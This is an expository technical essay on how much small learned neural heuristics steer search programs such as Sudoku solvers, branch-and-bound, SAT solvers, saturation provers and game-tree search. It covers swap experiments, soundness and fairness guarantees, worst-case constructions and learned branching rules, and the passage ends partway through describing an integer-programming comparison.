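# How much a small learned heuristic can steer an otherwise transparent search system

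## How search programs work and what it means to steer one

A search system is a computer program that looks for an answer by trying steps that explicit rules allow. Airlines use such programs to schedule crews, engineers use them to check circuit designs, and chess players use them to analyse games. Often the rules allow several next steps, and the program must choose which to try first. Each such moment is a choice point, and the rule or function that makes the choice is a heuristic. For decades programmers wrote heuristics by hand. More recently researchers have fitted them to data, and a learned heuristic is now often a small neural network inside an otherwise unchanged program.

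An outsider can follow such a program step by step, except where the network chooses. How much the network determines what the whole program does, and whether the outsider could tell, depends on the kind of search and on what counts as an effect.

### A Sudoku solver as an example

*Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Norvig, 2006) describes a solver of about one page of code, built around two rules. If a square has only one possible digit left, the program removes that digit from all other squares in the same row, column and box. If a row, column or box has only one place left for a digit, the program puts the digit there. These rules alone solve some easy puzzles. On one hard puzzle, they left 61 squares open, with about 4.6 × 10³⁸ possible combinations of digits. The program then guesses a digit for an open square and applies the two rules again. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and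 tries another digit.

Each guess requires choosing a square and a digit. Norvig's program used a common heuristic to choose the square with the fewest digits left, because a first guess among two digits is wrong only half the time, while a first guess among seven is wrong about six times in seven. It then tried the digits in numerical order. With these heuristics, it solved the hard puzzle after looking at 25 possibilities.

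When the program tried digits in numerical order, it took 189 seconds on one randomly generated puzzle, compared with the usual hundredth of a second. Norvig then shuffled the order of the digits and ran the same puzzle 30 times. The program finished in under 0.02 seconds in 27 runs and took about 190 seconds in the other three. Norvig guesses that one unlucky combination of early digits leads to a part of the search where the program needs all that time to reach a contradiction.

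Most searches have a budget, a limit on the time, instructions or positions they can use before stopping. Norvig set no budget, but if he had set one of one second, 27 of the 30 runs would have ended with a filled grid and the other three without one.

The solver is sound and complete whatever order it tries the digits in. Sound means that every answer it gives obeys the puzzle's rules, so a grid it returns never has two sevens in the same row. Complete means that, given unlimited time, it finds an answer whenever one exists, because it undoes a wrong guess and tries the remaining digits. The search can be slow. One of Norvig's random puzzles had no solution, and the program took 1,439 seconds to rule out every possibility.

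### Four kinds of search program

**Branch and bound** is the standard method for integer programs, which minimise a linear cost c·x subject to linear constraints Ax ≤ b, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement. The optimum of this easier problem, the relaxation, costs no more than any whole-number solution, so it gives a lower bound. If the relaxed solution sets one of the whole-number variables to 3.6, the solver splits the problem in two, with the variable at most 3 in one part and at least 4 in the other, and repeats the process on each part. The best whole-number solution so far gives an upper bound, and the solver discards any part that provably cannot beat it. The search ends when the bounds meet. If the budget runs out earlier, the solver can usually still return its best solution with a guarantee, for example that it lies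 within 2% of the optimum. The main choice point is which variable to split on, and the heuristic that decides this is the branching rule. *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network that later work usually takes as its standard. The network receives a graph with the variables on one side, the constraints on the other, and a link wherever a variable occurs in a constraint. It returns a probability for each candidate variable.

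**SAT solving** is the search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives, such as "A or not B", at least one of which must hold. A 9×9 Sudoku, for example, can be written with one variable for each statement "this cell holds this digit", which takes 729 variables and 11,988 clauses. The solver picks a variable, gives it a truth value, and fills in whatever values the clauses then force. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it, adds a clause that rules out that combination, and jumps back to an earlier point. It occasionally restarts, keeping the most useful of the clauses it has added. The choice point is which variable to pick next and which truth value to try first. In *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (Tönshoff and Grohe, 2025), a network receives the formula as a graph once, before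 the search begins, and returns a weight and a preferred truth value for every variable. The solver keeps its own running score for each variable, multiplies it by the weight, and picks the variable with the largest product.

**Saturation theorem proving** works by contradiction. The prover adds the negation of the statement to be proved to the axioms, turns everything into clauses, and derives consequences until it reaches the empty clause, which is a contradiction. It keeps an active set of clauses that it has already combined with one another in every way the rules permit, and a passive set of clauses still waiting. In each round, the prover moves one clause from the passive set to the active set, draws all inferences between it and the active clauses, and adds the conclusions to the passive set. The clause-selection heuristic decides which passive clause to move. Hand-written heuristics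 usually alternate between the oldest clause and the one with the fewest symbols. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) replaces this rule in Vampire, a leading prover, with a network that receives the clause's structure, its derivation history and a dozen simple features such as its age. The network gives each clause a single score, and the prover selects the clause with the best one. A perfect heuristic would select only clauses that end up in the proof, leaving almost no search to do.

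**Game-tree search** looks for a good move by playing out possible continuations. Alpha-beta search, the classic method in chess programs, looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions where it stops using a heuristic called the evaluation function, and carries the scores back up the tree on the assumption that each side plays its best move. It skips a line as soon as one reply shows that the line cannot change the result. A heuristic can also choose the order in which moves are tried, but the evaluation function is more consequential. A network used as the evaluation function takes a position and returns one number. Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one path at a time. It follows moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried, adds a new position at the end, estimates that position's worth, and updates the averages along the path. A network used in this search takes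 the position and typically returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the outcome. The best-known example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, where the rules of Go limit which moves the network can propose.

Game programs differ from the other three in how much their answers depend on the scores. Anyone can check a SAT solver's answer by putting the values into the formula, without using the scores that led to it. A chess program rarely searches to the end of the game, so its choice of move depends on the scores, and the rules guarantee only that the move is legal.

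### What an outsider can and cannot read

All four kinds of program can keep a complete log. A SAT solver can record every guess, every forced value and every learned clause. A theorem prover can list, for each clause in a proof, the parent clauses and the rule that produced it. Anyone with enough time can check an entry against the stated rule, and in this sense the system is transparent. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that join neural networks to symbolic reasoning, concludes that the outputs of network-guided search can be verified but its decision-making is opaque. It notes that AlphaGo cannot explain why a move is promising.

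The network's opacity is limited. Developers can publish its weights and log every score, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but the scores come without reasons. Norvig's rule for picking squares comes with an argument that a reader can accept or dispute, while Vampire's network returns only a number. As Suda explains, that number has only relative meaning: if one clause scores higher than another by d, the trained policy makes it e^d times as likely to come next. The score doesn't refer to any property of the clause that a reader could argue about. Hand-written heuristics are not always much better. The open-source integer-programming solver SCIP has more than 1,600 settings, and few users could explain every default value, though a person can at least read a hand-written rule from start to finish.

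These networks are small compared with large language models, which have billions of parameters. *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) reports that a recent network for guiding Vampire has about 0.25 million weights and takes up one megabyte on disk. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, 2026) reports 64,000 parameters for the standard branching network. A small network can still have a large influence, because the program may run it thousands of times in a single search or apply the same weights at every branching decision.

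### Four effects

A heuristic has a **workload effect** when it changes how much work it takes to reach an answer. In *G-RRM*, Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score every pairing of cell and digit in a Sudoku grid, then had a simple backtracking solver try digits in the order of those scores. On 9×9 puzzles, the median number of dead ends fell from 2,865 to zero, and the median solving time fell from 20.5 to 0.6 milliseconds. These times exclude the network's computation, which the team ran beforehand.

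A **coverage effect** is a change in whether the search finds an answer within its budget. On 5,000 test problems from Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics, Vampire's default strategy proved 1,543, and the same strategy with a trained network for clause selection proved 3,101. Chvalovský and colleagues allowed each attempt 32 billion processor instructions, or about 12 seconds. A coverage effect occurs when a heuristic changes how much work a search takes enough to determine whether it finishes within the budget. With a longer budget, the default strategy might have proved theorems it missed. In branch and bound, the effect can be milder, because an interrupted solver may still return a usable solution with a wider gap between its bounds.

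A **selection effect** occurs when several answers are acceptable and the heuristic changes which one the program returns. The 30 shuffled runs of Norvig's slow puzzle found 13 different valid solutions. The choice hardly matters for a puzzle, but two crew schedules of equal cost can affect the same pilot very differently, and a check that the schedule is valid and optimal would pass both.

The last is the **correctness effect**, where the heuristic changes whether the answer is right. This requires a setting where the guarantee of a right answer depends on the heuristic, such as finding the shortest solution to a sliding or switching puzzle. The usual method, A* search, uses an estimate of the distance still to go, and the standard guarantee of a shortest solution requires that the estimate never be too high. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026)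 tests whether learned estimates meet this requirement on a 3×3 version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. The puzzle has only 512 states, so every true distance can be computed. A network with ordinary training overestimated the distance in 69 states (13.48%), while two versions built to avoid overestimates made none. An overestimate does not always lead to a longer solution, but it removes the guarantee, so a program that still labels its result "shortest" may be wrong.

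In chess the selection effect and the correctness effect are hard to separate, because for most positions nobody knows the right move.

### Swap experiments

The most direct way to measure any of these effects is a swap experiment, which runs the same program on the same problems and changes only the heuristic. Any change in the results then comes from the heuristic. Norvig's shuffling of the digits was a small experiment of this kind. *LASER* (2026) describes a system that makes such swaps easy. It searches for proofs that a separate checker must accept, and it can use any of three policies: a fixed priority rule, a small fitted formula or a language model. Each policy receives the same list of possible actions and returns only an ordering. A learned policy can change how fast the system finds a proof and what it finds within its budget, but not whether the checker accepts a given proof.

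In practice, replacing a fast rule with a network usually changes both the picks and how long each pick takes. Bayramoğlu and colleagues ran the standard branching network on an ordinary processor and again on a graphics card, over 20 large set-covering problems with five random seeds each. Both versions build the same search tree, yet within an hour the solver finished 19 of the 100 runs on the processor and 63 with the graphics card. In Suda's experiments, the network used about a third of the instruction budget. The guided prover still performed better, because it needed on average 5.5 times fewer clause selections on problems that both it and the unguided prover solved.

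Counting steps instead of seconds removes the effect of hardware from the comparison, but the count can miss some of the work. SCIP's default branching rule sometimes solves trial subproblems before it picks a variable, and the results can shrink the tree without the trial work being counted as steps. Bayramoğlu and colleagues therefore do not compare its step counts with those of the learned rules. Sometimes a second component changes along with the heuristic. Vampire's default strategy discards clauses that it is unlikely to reach before the deadline, and Suda turned this feature off in the guided version because it no longer helped. A separate run of the default strategy without the feature makes it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

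Even a clean swap of one heuristic for another has limits. It measures only the difference between those two, so a small difference may only mean that they make similar picks. A much better or much worse heuristic could still change the results a great deal. The result also may not hold for problems outside the test. Chvalovský and colleagues found that Vampire, when guided by a network trained on one collection of problems, usually did worse on the other collections than it did with its default strategy. A swap doesn't explain why one heuristic does better, either. And it requires a copy of the program in which the heuristic can be changed, which a pilot who receives only the finished schedule does not have.

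## What can be proved about a heuristic's influence

A swap experiment covers only the problems in its test set and the heuristics it compares. A proof can cover more, because some limits on a heuristic's influence follow from the rules of the search and so hold for every heuristic, including networks not yet trained.

### Why the order of steps cannot make an answer false

Suppose a theorem prover may add a clause only if it follows from clauses the prover already has. The first addition follows from the starting set, the second follows from the starting set and the first addition, and so on, so every added clause follows from the starting set. This holds however the prover chooses its next step. If it reaches the empty clause, the starting set is contradictory, whether a careful rule, a neural network or a coin toss made the choices.

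Backtracking programs also give negative answers, such as "this puzzle has no solution". These are right if every split covers all cases and the program abandons a case only after deriving a contradiction in it. A whole number is either at most 3 or at least 4, so splitting a variable at 3.6 loses no whole-number solution, and neither does splitting a different variable. *Learning to Branch*, by Balcan, Dick and colleagues, states more generally that any policy for selecting variables preserves the soundness of a typical sound tree search. Because this argument covers only the search rules, a programming error can still produce a false answer. This is one reason some solvers also write a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a separate program can check.

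A program can guarantee that the answers it returns are correct, even if some of its steps are invalid, by checking each answer first. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (Komissarov, 2026) studies Sudoku solvers in which a network rules out digits and the program returns the finished grid only if it passes an exact check, and otherwise abstains. The guarantee depends only on the check, so it holds for every search policy, "whether learned, heuristic, or adversarial". It is narrower than a guarantee that every step is valid, because it covers only the grids that the program returns. The network can still wrongly rule out a digit that the solution needs, as it did in all 43 failures that Komissarov traced on one set of hard puzzles. A hostile policy could make the program abstain on every puzzle without violating the guarantee.

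Soundness does not limit how much a heuristic can influence which valid solution the program returns. Suppose a Sudoku has several solutions, and the heuristic always guesses the digit that one chosen solution has in the square. The rules force a digit only when every solution consistent with the guesses has it, so they never contradict the chosen solution, and the program returns it without a wrong guess. A heuristic designed to favor a particular valid crew schedule could steer a backtracking scheduler to it in the same way. A trained network has no such target unless someone gives it one, but the rules would not prevent it from steering the search to that target.

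This assumes that the heuristic only orders the options. Some heuristics also discard options, as Vampire's default strategy does with some clauses. Any contradiction Vampire finds is still real, but running out of clauses without finding one does not show that the statement has no proof. In branch and bound, a heuristic that discards part of the search space without proof that it contains no better solution may discard the optimum. If that happens and the program does not account for it, the program will report a worse solution as optimal.

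A search that stops early is still correct if it reports what it has so far, as an interrupted branch-and-bound solver can. It can go wrong when the heuristic's scores decide that the search is over. A* stops when no unfinished route looks shorter than the one it has found, so an estimate that is too high can make it miss a shorter route.

In other programs, including chess programs, the heuristic's score largely determines the answer. Some networks fill in a whole Sudoku grid with no exact check afterwards. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) report in *Position* that one of these, SATNet, scored 98.3% on test puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, like those in its training data, and 3.2% on puzzles with 17 to 34.

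### Fairness

A sound saturation program may still never find an answer, because its passive set can grow forever. A Sudoku solver has only finitely many digits to try, so it eventually gets through them whatever order it uses.

A prover's starting set might contain a contradiction, q and not q, and two harmless clauses: p holds of 0, and if p holds of x then it holds of x+1. The harmless clauses yield p(1), p(2), p(3) and so on without end. If the clause-selection heuristic always ranks clauses about p above clauses about q, the prover runs forever, although selecting q and then not q would have revealed the contradiction at once.

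Fairness rules this out. *Coming to Terms with Quantified Reasoning* (2016) defines it for saturation as the requirement that the selection strategy select every possible inference at some step. Without it, the prover may lose completeness. A prover that works clause by clause must therefore eventually select every clause it hasn't found redundant. *Given Clause Loops* (Blanchette, Qiu and Tourret, 2025) gives computer-checked completeness proofs for four standard versions of the prover's main loop, assuming that the inference rules are complete and the queues are fair.

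A prover can meet the condition by keeping a second queue ordered by age. The prover in *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020) repeatedly takes *a* clauses from the age queue, then *c* clauses from a queue ordered by a learned cost. New clauses join the back of the age queue, so the number ahead of any waiting clause never rises, and the prover reaches it after finitely many rounds however bad the learned costs are. *ENIGMA Anonymous* (2020) describes a system in which the learned model selects either every clause or about half of them, depending on the mode. In the second mode, the prover's ordinary heuristic selects the rest, so the combined selection is fair if that heuristic is fair.

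Suda's version of Vampire uses a single queue ordered by the network's scores, and a clause keeps its score for the whole run. A single queue can be fair, meaning that it eventually reaches every clause. If a problem uses finitely many symbols, there are only finitely many different clauses of any given length, so a queue that puts short clauses first is fair as long as the prover deletes duplicates. A similar proof for a network's queue would have to show that only finitely many clauses can ever score above any given one. Nothing in the network's design ensures this. The network receives each clause's age as an input, so it may have learned to favour old clauses, but it may equally favour an endless series of new ones. Suda sometimes adds random noise to the scores, but the prover draws the noise only once per clause, so a clause that gets a low score keeps it.

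Losing completeness matters little in practice. Fairness is a guarantee about unlimited time, but Suda's main experiments stopped after about ten seconds, and a fair prover can also fail to find a proof in that time. Vampire's default strategy is also incomplete because it discards clauses. Anyone who wants completeness can restore it by occasionally selecting a clause from an age queue, though this slows the search somewhat.

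### An example with 22 variables

The workload effect has no such protection, as a very small formula shows. The four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" each rule out one of the four combinations of truth values for a and b, so the formula has no solution. The formula can also include 20 variables that are unrelated to a and b and that no clause forces to be true or false.

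If a plain backtracking solver splits on *a* first, it sets *a* to true. The third clause then forces *b* to be true, and the fourth contradicts this by forcing *b* to be false. The solver then sets *a* to false, and the first two clauses contradict each other in the same way. The search tree has two leaves, and the solver never assigns the other 20 variables.

If the heuristic picks the 20 unrelated variables first, the solver sets all of them before it reaches a. It then finds the same two contradictions, goes back, changes the last unrelated variable, and finds them again. It does this for each of the 2²⁰ combinations, so the tree has 2 × 2²⁰ = 2,097,152 leaves. Both orders give the right answer, but this one takes about a million times as much work. Each additional unrelated variable doubles the ratio.

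With clause learning, the bad order hardly matters. The solver sets the 20 unrelated variables and then sets a to true, which makes "not a or b" and "not a or not b" contradict each other. It combines these into a new clause, "not a", which mentions none of the 20 guesses, and jumps back to the beginning. Now a must be false, so the formula's first two clauses contradict each other, and no guess is left to undo. After two conflicts and 20 wasted guesses, the solver has proved that there is no solution. The branching heuristic's influence therefore depends heavily on what else the program does.

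### A problem that no branching rule can shorten

Sometimes every choice is equally bad. Robert Jeroslow published an example in 1974: find values of 0 or 1 for x₁, …, xₙ such that

2(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) = n, where n is odd.

The left side is even and the right side is odd, so there is no solution. Branch and bound doesn't detect this, because its relaxation allows fractions. The variables only have to add up to n/2, which they can do if one of them is one half.

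Suppose the solver has fixed at most (n−1)/2 variables. If it set them all to 1, their sum is still below n/2, and if it set them all to 0, more than n/2 variables remain. In either case the remaining variables can bring the sum to n/2. The relaxation therefore has a solution at every node down to depth (n−1)/2, and the solver can't discard any node before then. The tree has at least 2^((n−1)/2) nodes whichever variables the solver picks, which is more than a million with 41 variables and about 10¹⁵ with 101.

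Training a network cannot help here, because all the variables play the same role in the equation, but adding a rule can. If the solver is allowed to divide the equation by 2 and use the fact that a sum of whole numbers cannot equal a fraction, it finishes in one step. The rules set the minimum amount of work, and the heuristic determines only how much more the program does.

### How large the gap can be

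Balcan and colleagues joined a small copy of Jeroslow's problem to a large one and proved how much a single number can affect a search. The number is a weight, μ, in a common rule for choosing which variable to branch on. For each candidate variable, the solver calculates how much the bound would change in each half after a split. It multiplies the smaller change by μ and the larger by 1 − μ, adds the two, and splits on the variable with the highest total.

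Their problem has n variables, with three in the small copy and n − 3 in the large one. The search can stop once it shows that either copy has no solution. For any threshold μ* between 1/3 and 1/2, and any even n of at least 6, they constructed an infinite family of such problems for which the tree has a constant number of nodes, regardless of n, if μ is below μ*, and 2^((n−4)/2) nodes if μ is above it. With 50 variables, the larger tree has about 8.4 million nodes.

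The size of the tree depends on which variable the solver picks first. With eight variables, two are fractional at the start, one from each copy. The variable from the large copy scores 1/2, up to a scaling factor, and the one from the small copy scores 3/4 − μ/(4μ*). The second score is larger exactly when μ is below μ*. Under this scoring rule, the solver stays on the copy it starts with until it finishes. A network that started on the large copy and stayed there would build the same enormous tree.

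Tuning by trial doesn't reliably avoid this. For any interval between 1/3 and 1/2, Balcan and colleagues constructed a mix of problems on which every weight inside the interval gives a tree of constant size, while every weight outside it gives an exponentially large tree on average. A developer who tests only a fixed list of weights could miss the interval. For any single problem, though, the range of weights divides into finitely many regions, and the solver builds the same tree for every weight within a region. A small change in the weight therefore usually has no effect, but crossing into another region can change the tree abruptly.

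The effect is smaller on ordinary problems. In one set of simulated auctions, Balcan and colleagues found that considering only the smaller change gave trees about twice as large as the best weight did. They also note that finding even a near-best variable for the first split is NP-hard in the worst case, so no fast method, learned or hand-written, can always do it unless P = NP.

**Hard formulas for SAT solvers.** Clause learning made up for the bad variable order in the 22-variable example, but it cannot make up for every bad order. *Hard Examples for Common Variable Decision Heuristics* (Vinyals, 2020) constructs formulas that keep the most successful hand-written heuristics from finding a short proof. These heuristics tend to pick variables that were recently involved in contradictions. Each formula has an easy part with a short proof, several hard parts, and some clauses connecting them.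 Once the solver has set two particular variables in the easy part to false, the connecting clauses force a chain of values that ends in a contradiction involving a whole hard part. The scores of all the variables in that part rise, so the solver picks them next, reaches another contradiction among them, and never returns to the easy part.

Vinyals proved that the formulas have proofs of polynomial length, but that solvers with such a heuristic need exponential time except with exponentially small probability. The theorem assumes that the solver first tries "false" for each new variable and, for some of the heuristics, that it handles tied scores in a particular way. It holds regardless of which clauses the solver forgets or when it restarts. In Vinyals's experiments, solvers using four common heuristics failed to solve the larger formulas within an hour, even with 32 random shufflings of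 each formula. A solver using a fixed order that takes the easy variables first finished in under a second. Someone who knew how the formulas worked chose that order, so the comparison shows how large the gap can be, not what a network would achieve.

The theorem may partly apply to learned guidance. Tönshoff and Grohe's network multiplies the solver's own variable scores by positive weights, so a variable with a score of zero still ranks below any variable with a nonzero score, and the solver still favors variables from past contradictions. However, the network also chooses which truth value to try first, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

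*Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (2023) notes that, with the right choices, a clause-learning (CDCL) solver can reproduce any resolution proof of length L in at most about n⁴L steps, where n is the number of variables in the formula. Resolution is the standard formal system for reasoning with clauses. The solver's heuristics still have to make those choices, and unless P = NP, no deterministic algorithm can always find short resolution proofs efficiently.

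Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) prove in *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* that a clause-learning solver with a simple, fully specified heuristic needs only polynomial time on certain formulas. Plain backtracking, which they call DPLL, needs exponential time on the same formulas even with perfect choices. The formulas state that n things stand in an order with no smallest one, which is false for any finite n. Going by their description of the clause-learning solver's run, it learns 12 clauses when n is 6 and 4,947 when n is 100.

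That heuristic adds 1 to a variable's score whenever the variable appears in a newly learned clause, and after each conflict it multiplies all the old scores by a decay factor of at most 1/2. What remains of a variable's earlier points is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which is always less than 1, so every variable in the newest clause outranks every variable outside it. The solver therefore keeps working on what it has just learned. With a decay factor above 1/2 this argument fails, though the solver may still do well. Samar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the solver Glucose took polynomial time on these formulas with a factor of 0.6 but not with 0.95. The proof also assumes that the solver restarts after every conflict and keeps every learned clause, which practical solvers do not do.

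**Backdoor variables.** In the 22-variable example, the search's performance depended on choosing *a* early. *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman) gives a general definition of such variables. It assumes a fast procedure, such as filling in forced values, that solves easy problems and rejects the rest. A set of variables is a backdoor if some choice of values for them lets the procedure find a solution. It is a strong backdoor if every choice of values lets the procedure either find a solution or prove that none exists. In the example, *a* alone is a strong backdoor.

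Practical problems can have small backdoors. Williams and colleagues recorded how few variables a randomised solver had to set before its simplification procedure could solve the rest. A logistics problem with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of 12, and a circuit problem with 8,704 variables had one of 53. Once the 12 variables are known, a solver needs to try at most 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of values. Finding them is hard because there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783. A small heuristic that recognises such variables therefore eliminates most of the search, even if it makes only a dozen good choices.

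These measurements cover only problems that have a solution. Proving that a problem has no solution requires a strong backdoor, which may be much larger. The sizes found for one solver's simplification procedure also may not hold for another's.

### Two limits on the damage

Two simple results limit what a bad network can do in a solver, despite the exponential gaps.

The first result concerns A*, which keeps a list of places it has reached and extends the route with the smallest sum of the cost so far, g, and the estimated remaining cost, h. If the estimate is never more than w times the true remaining cost, with w at least 1, then the route A* returns costs at most w times the optimum. Until A* finishes, its list always includes some place on a cheapest route, reached at the lowest possible cost. If the true remaining cost from there is r, the sum for that place is at most g + w·r, which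 is at most w times the full cost of the cheapest route, g + r. A* stops only when a finished route has the smallest sum on the list. A finished route has no remaining cost to estimate, so its sum is its actual cost, which must therefore be at most w times the optimum.

If the shortest route has length 10 and the network never overestimates the remaining distance by more than 20%, A* returns a route of length at most 12. The proof assumes that the program reconsiders a place when it finds a shorter way there. It also requires a known limit on the network's overestimates, and for a trained network usually nobody knows one. Checking every estimate would reveal the limit, as in the small Lights Out puzzle, but larger puzzles can have too many states to check.

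A designer can limit how far the network overestimates the distance to the goal. Many puzzles have a crude hand-written estimate that is never too high. If the program multiplies that estimate by 1.2 and lowers the network's output to the result whenever it is higher, no estimate can exceed the true distance by more than 20%, even if the network's scores are nonsense.

The second result limits how much a bad network can slow the search. Two copies of the solver, one with the network and one without, each get half of the processor's time, and both stop when either finishes. If the unguided copy alone would take T seconds and the guided copy alone would take G, the pair takes at most twice the smaller of T and G, plus a little for switching. If the network would turn a one-minute search into a thousand-year one, the pair still finishes in about two minutes. If the unguided copy gets only a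 tenth of the time, the worst case rises to 10T, but a search with a good network takes only about 11% longer than the guided copy would alone.

The guided and unguided copies must split time rather than steps, because the network may make each guided step much slower. They also need separate memories. An age queue inside a single prover does not give the same bound, because the clauses the network selects produce new clauses that clutter the search for both queues. With a fixed time budget, the pair is guaranteed to solve only what the unguided copy solves in half that time, so it may miss some problems that the unguided copy would solve with the full budget.

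The shares need not be equal. Balcan and colleagues describe earlier work on learning from past problems how to divide the time among several solvers so that the expected running time is nearly the lowest possible. None of these schemes controls the selection effect. If the guided copy finishes first, the program returns the answer the network led that copy to.

### Errors in game trees

Neither limit helps much in chess, where the network can affect whether the chosen move is right. One can still ask whether searching deeper makes the evaluation function's errors grow or shrink.

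The heuristic's worst-case error does not grow with search depth. Suppose every score at the edge of the search is within ε of the position's true value. Taking the highest or lowest of several scores cannot increase the largest error, so the value at the root is also within ε. The chosen move is then at most 2ε worse than the best one. This bound is of limited use in chess. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a network that mistakes one lost position for a win has an error of about 2, and the bound then rules out no moves.

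The network's average error can grow as the search passes its judgments back up the tree. Suppose every position in a game has two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose also that the network misjudges each position at the edge of the search with probability 10%, independently of the others. One move earlier, the program recognizes a lost position only if it judges both of the resulting positions correctly. This happens 81% of the time, so the error rate rises to 19%. In a won position with one winning move, the program errs if it misjudges that move and judges the other correctly, which happens 9% of the time. If both moves win, it errs 1% of the time.

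The overall effect depends on the mix of won and lost positions. If outcomes at the edge of the search are independent and the share of won positions is the same at every level, that share must be about 62%. The average error rate then rises from 10% to 11.7% after one level and 14.1% after two. Small error rates grow by about half every two levels. Searching two moves deeper therefore makes the program's judgement worse unless the network misjudges the deeper positions at least a third less often.

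Donald Beal and Dana Nau each discovered this effect around 1980, and it puzzled researchers because chess programs played better when they searched deeper. Part of the explanation is that positions one move apart tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, both moves from a position always lead to the same outcome. The error rate in won positions then falls to 1% after one level, and if half of all positions are won, the average error rate across won and lost positions falls to about 2.8% after two. No choice of move matters in that case, and real games lie somewhere in between. Nau later found in artificial board games that the effect disappeared when neighbouring positions had similar values. Deep searches also reach checkmates and other finished games, which the program scores by the rules without using the network.

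These calculations assume that the network's errors are independent. A real network tends to misjudge similar positions in similar ways, so a deeper search may meet the same error at every position the network scores at the edge of the search. An opponent can also look for such positions deliberately, as people who attack Go programs have done, and an average error rate is a poor guide to how the system will perform against that opponent.

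## Swapping the branching rule in integer-programming solvers

On a specially constructed problem, a bad first branching choice can make a branch-and-bound tree exponentially larger. The differences are smaller on more ordinary problems. Bayramoğlu and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling found that naive branching can multiply solving time by more than eight. Most learned branching rules are designed to copy strong branching, an expert rule that makes good choices but takes too long.

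### Strong branching

Strong branching chooses a variable by trial. For each candidate, the solver tries the split, solves the relaxation of both halves, and notes how much the bound rises in each. If the relaxation costs z before the split, and z⁻ and z⁺ in the lower and upper halves, the candidate's score is

max(z⁻ − z, ε) × max(z⁺ − z, ε),

where ε is a tiny number such as 10⁻⁶. The solver splits on the candidate with the highest score. Multiplying the two gains favours variables that raise the bound in both halves. Gains of 4 and 4 give a score of 16, while gains of 8 and 0 give almost nothing.

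*Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (Strang, Alès and colleagues, 2026) includes a two-variable problem that can illustrate the calculation. The problem is to minimise −13x − 8y, where x + 2y ≤ 10, 5x + 2y ≤ 20, and x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 10. The relaxation's optimum is x = 2.5 and y = 3.75, with an objective value of −62.5. Both values are fractional, so both variables are candidates for branching.

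| Split on | Cost in lower half | Cost in upper half | Gains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (at most 2, or at least 3) | −58 | −59 | 4.5 and 3.5 | 15.75 |
| y (at most 3, or at least 4) | −60.4 | −58 | 2.1 and 4.5 | 9.45 |

Strong branching picks x. If the solver then explores the half containing the optimum first, the whole tree has five nodes. Splitting on y first gives seven. Both trees end at the same answer, x = 2 and y = 4, with an objective value of −58.

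The solver had to solve four trial relaxations to save two nodes. On larger problems, the trials take far more computation. In Bayramoğlu and colleagues' experiments, a single node of an independent-set problem can have more than 800 candidates, so choosing one means solving more than 1,600 linear programs. With strong branching at every node, their solver finished none of its 100 runs on large set-covering problems within an hour.

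As a compromise, practical solvers record how much the bound rose on average when they previously split on each variable. This average is called a pseudocost. SCIP's default rule runs strong branching on variables it has rarely split on and relies on pseudocosts for the others.

### Training a network to copy the expert

Gasse and colleagues started the current line of work by training a graph network to predict which variable strong branching would pick. For each of four families of problems, they generated 10,000 random examples and recorded 100,000 decisions. Training then adjusts the network's weights to minimise

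−(1/N) Σ log π(a* | s),

where s describes the search at a node, a* is the variable that strong branching picked there, π is the probability that the network gives to that variable, and N is the number of recorded decisions. The loss reaches zero only if the network gives the expert's choice a probability of 1 every time. The team decided against learning by trial and error because an untrained network builds enormous trees, which makes early training very slow.

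On new set-covering problems, the network's first choice matched strong branching's choice 65.5% of the time, and its top ten included that choice 98.2% of the time. On problems four times as large as those in training, the solver finished 70 of 100 runs within an hour with the network and 65 with SCIP's default rule. On large independent-set problems, it finished 29 runs with the network and 42 with the default rule. Gasse and colleagues also tried larger networks, which made slightly better choices but made solving slower.

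These results depended on a graphics card. In *Hybrid Models for Learning to Branch*, Gupta, Gasse and colleagues (2020) ran the same kind of network on an ordinary processor, which was all that commercial solvers used at the time. On their largest set-covering problems, with a 45-minute limit, the solver finished 36 of 60 runs with the network on a graphics card, none with it on the processor, and 27 with SCIP's default rule. They then built a hybrid that runs the graph network once, at the top of the tree, and uses a network that needs much less computation everywhere else. On an ordinary processor, the hybrid finished 26 runs on the largest problems. On medium-sized ones, it took a mean of 64 seconds, compared with 95 for the default rule.

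### A comparison with fitted formulas

Bayramoğlu and colleagues asked whether the job needs a neural network at all. They used the same four families:

- **Set covering:** choose the cheapest collection of sets that together include every item.
- **Combinatorial auctions:** accept the most valuable bids that do not compete for the same goods.
- **Facility location:** decide which sites to open and which customers each one serves.
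- **Maximum independent set:** find the largest group of points in a network with no two linked.

For each family they generated 20 small, 20 medium and 20 large problems. They ran every rule on each problem with five random seeds and a one-hour limit, which gave 100 runs per rule at each size.

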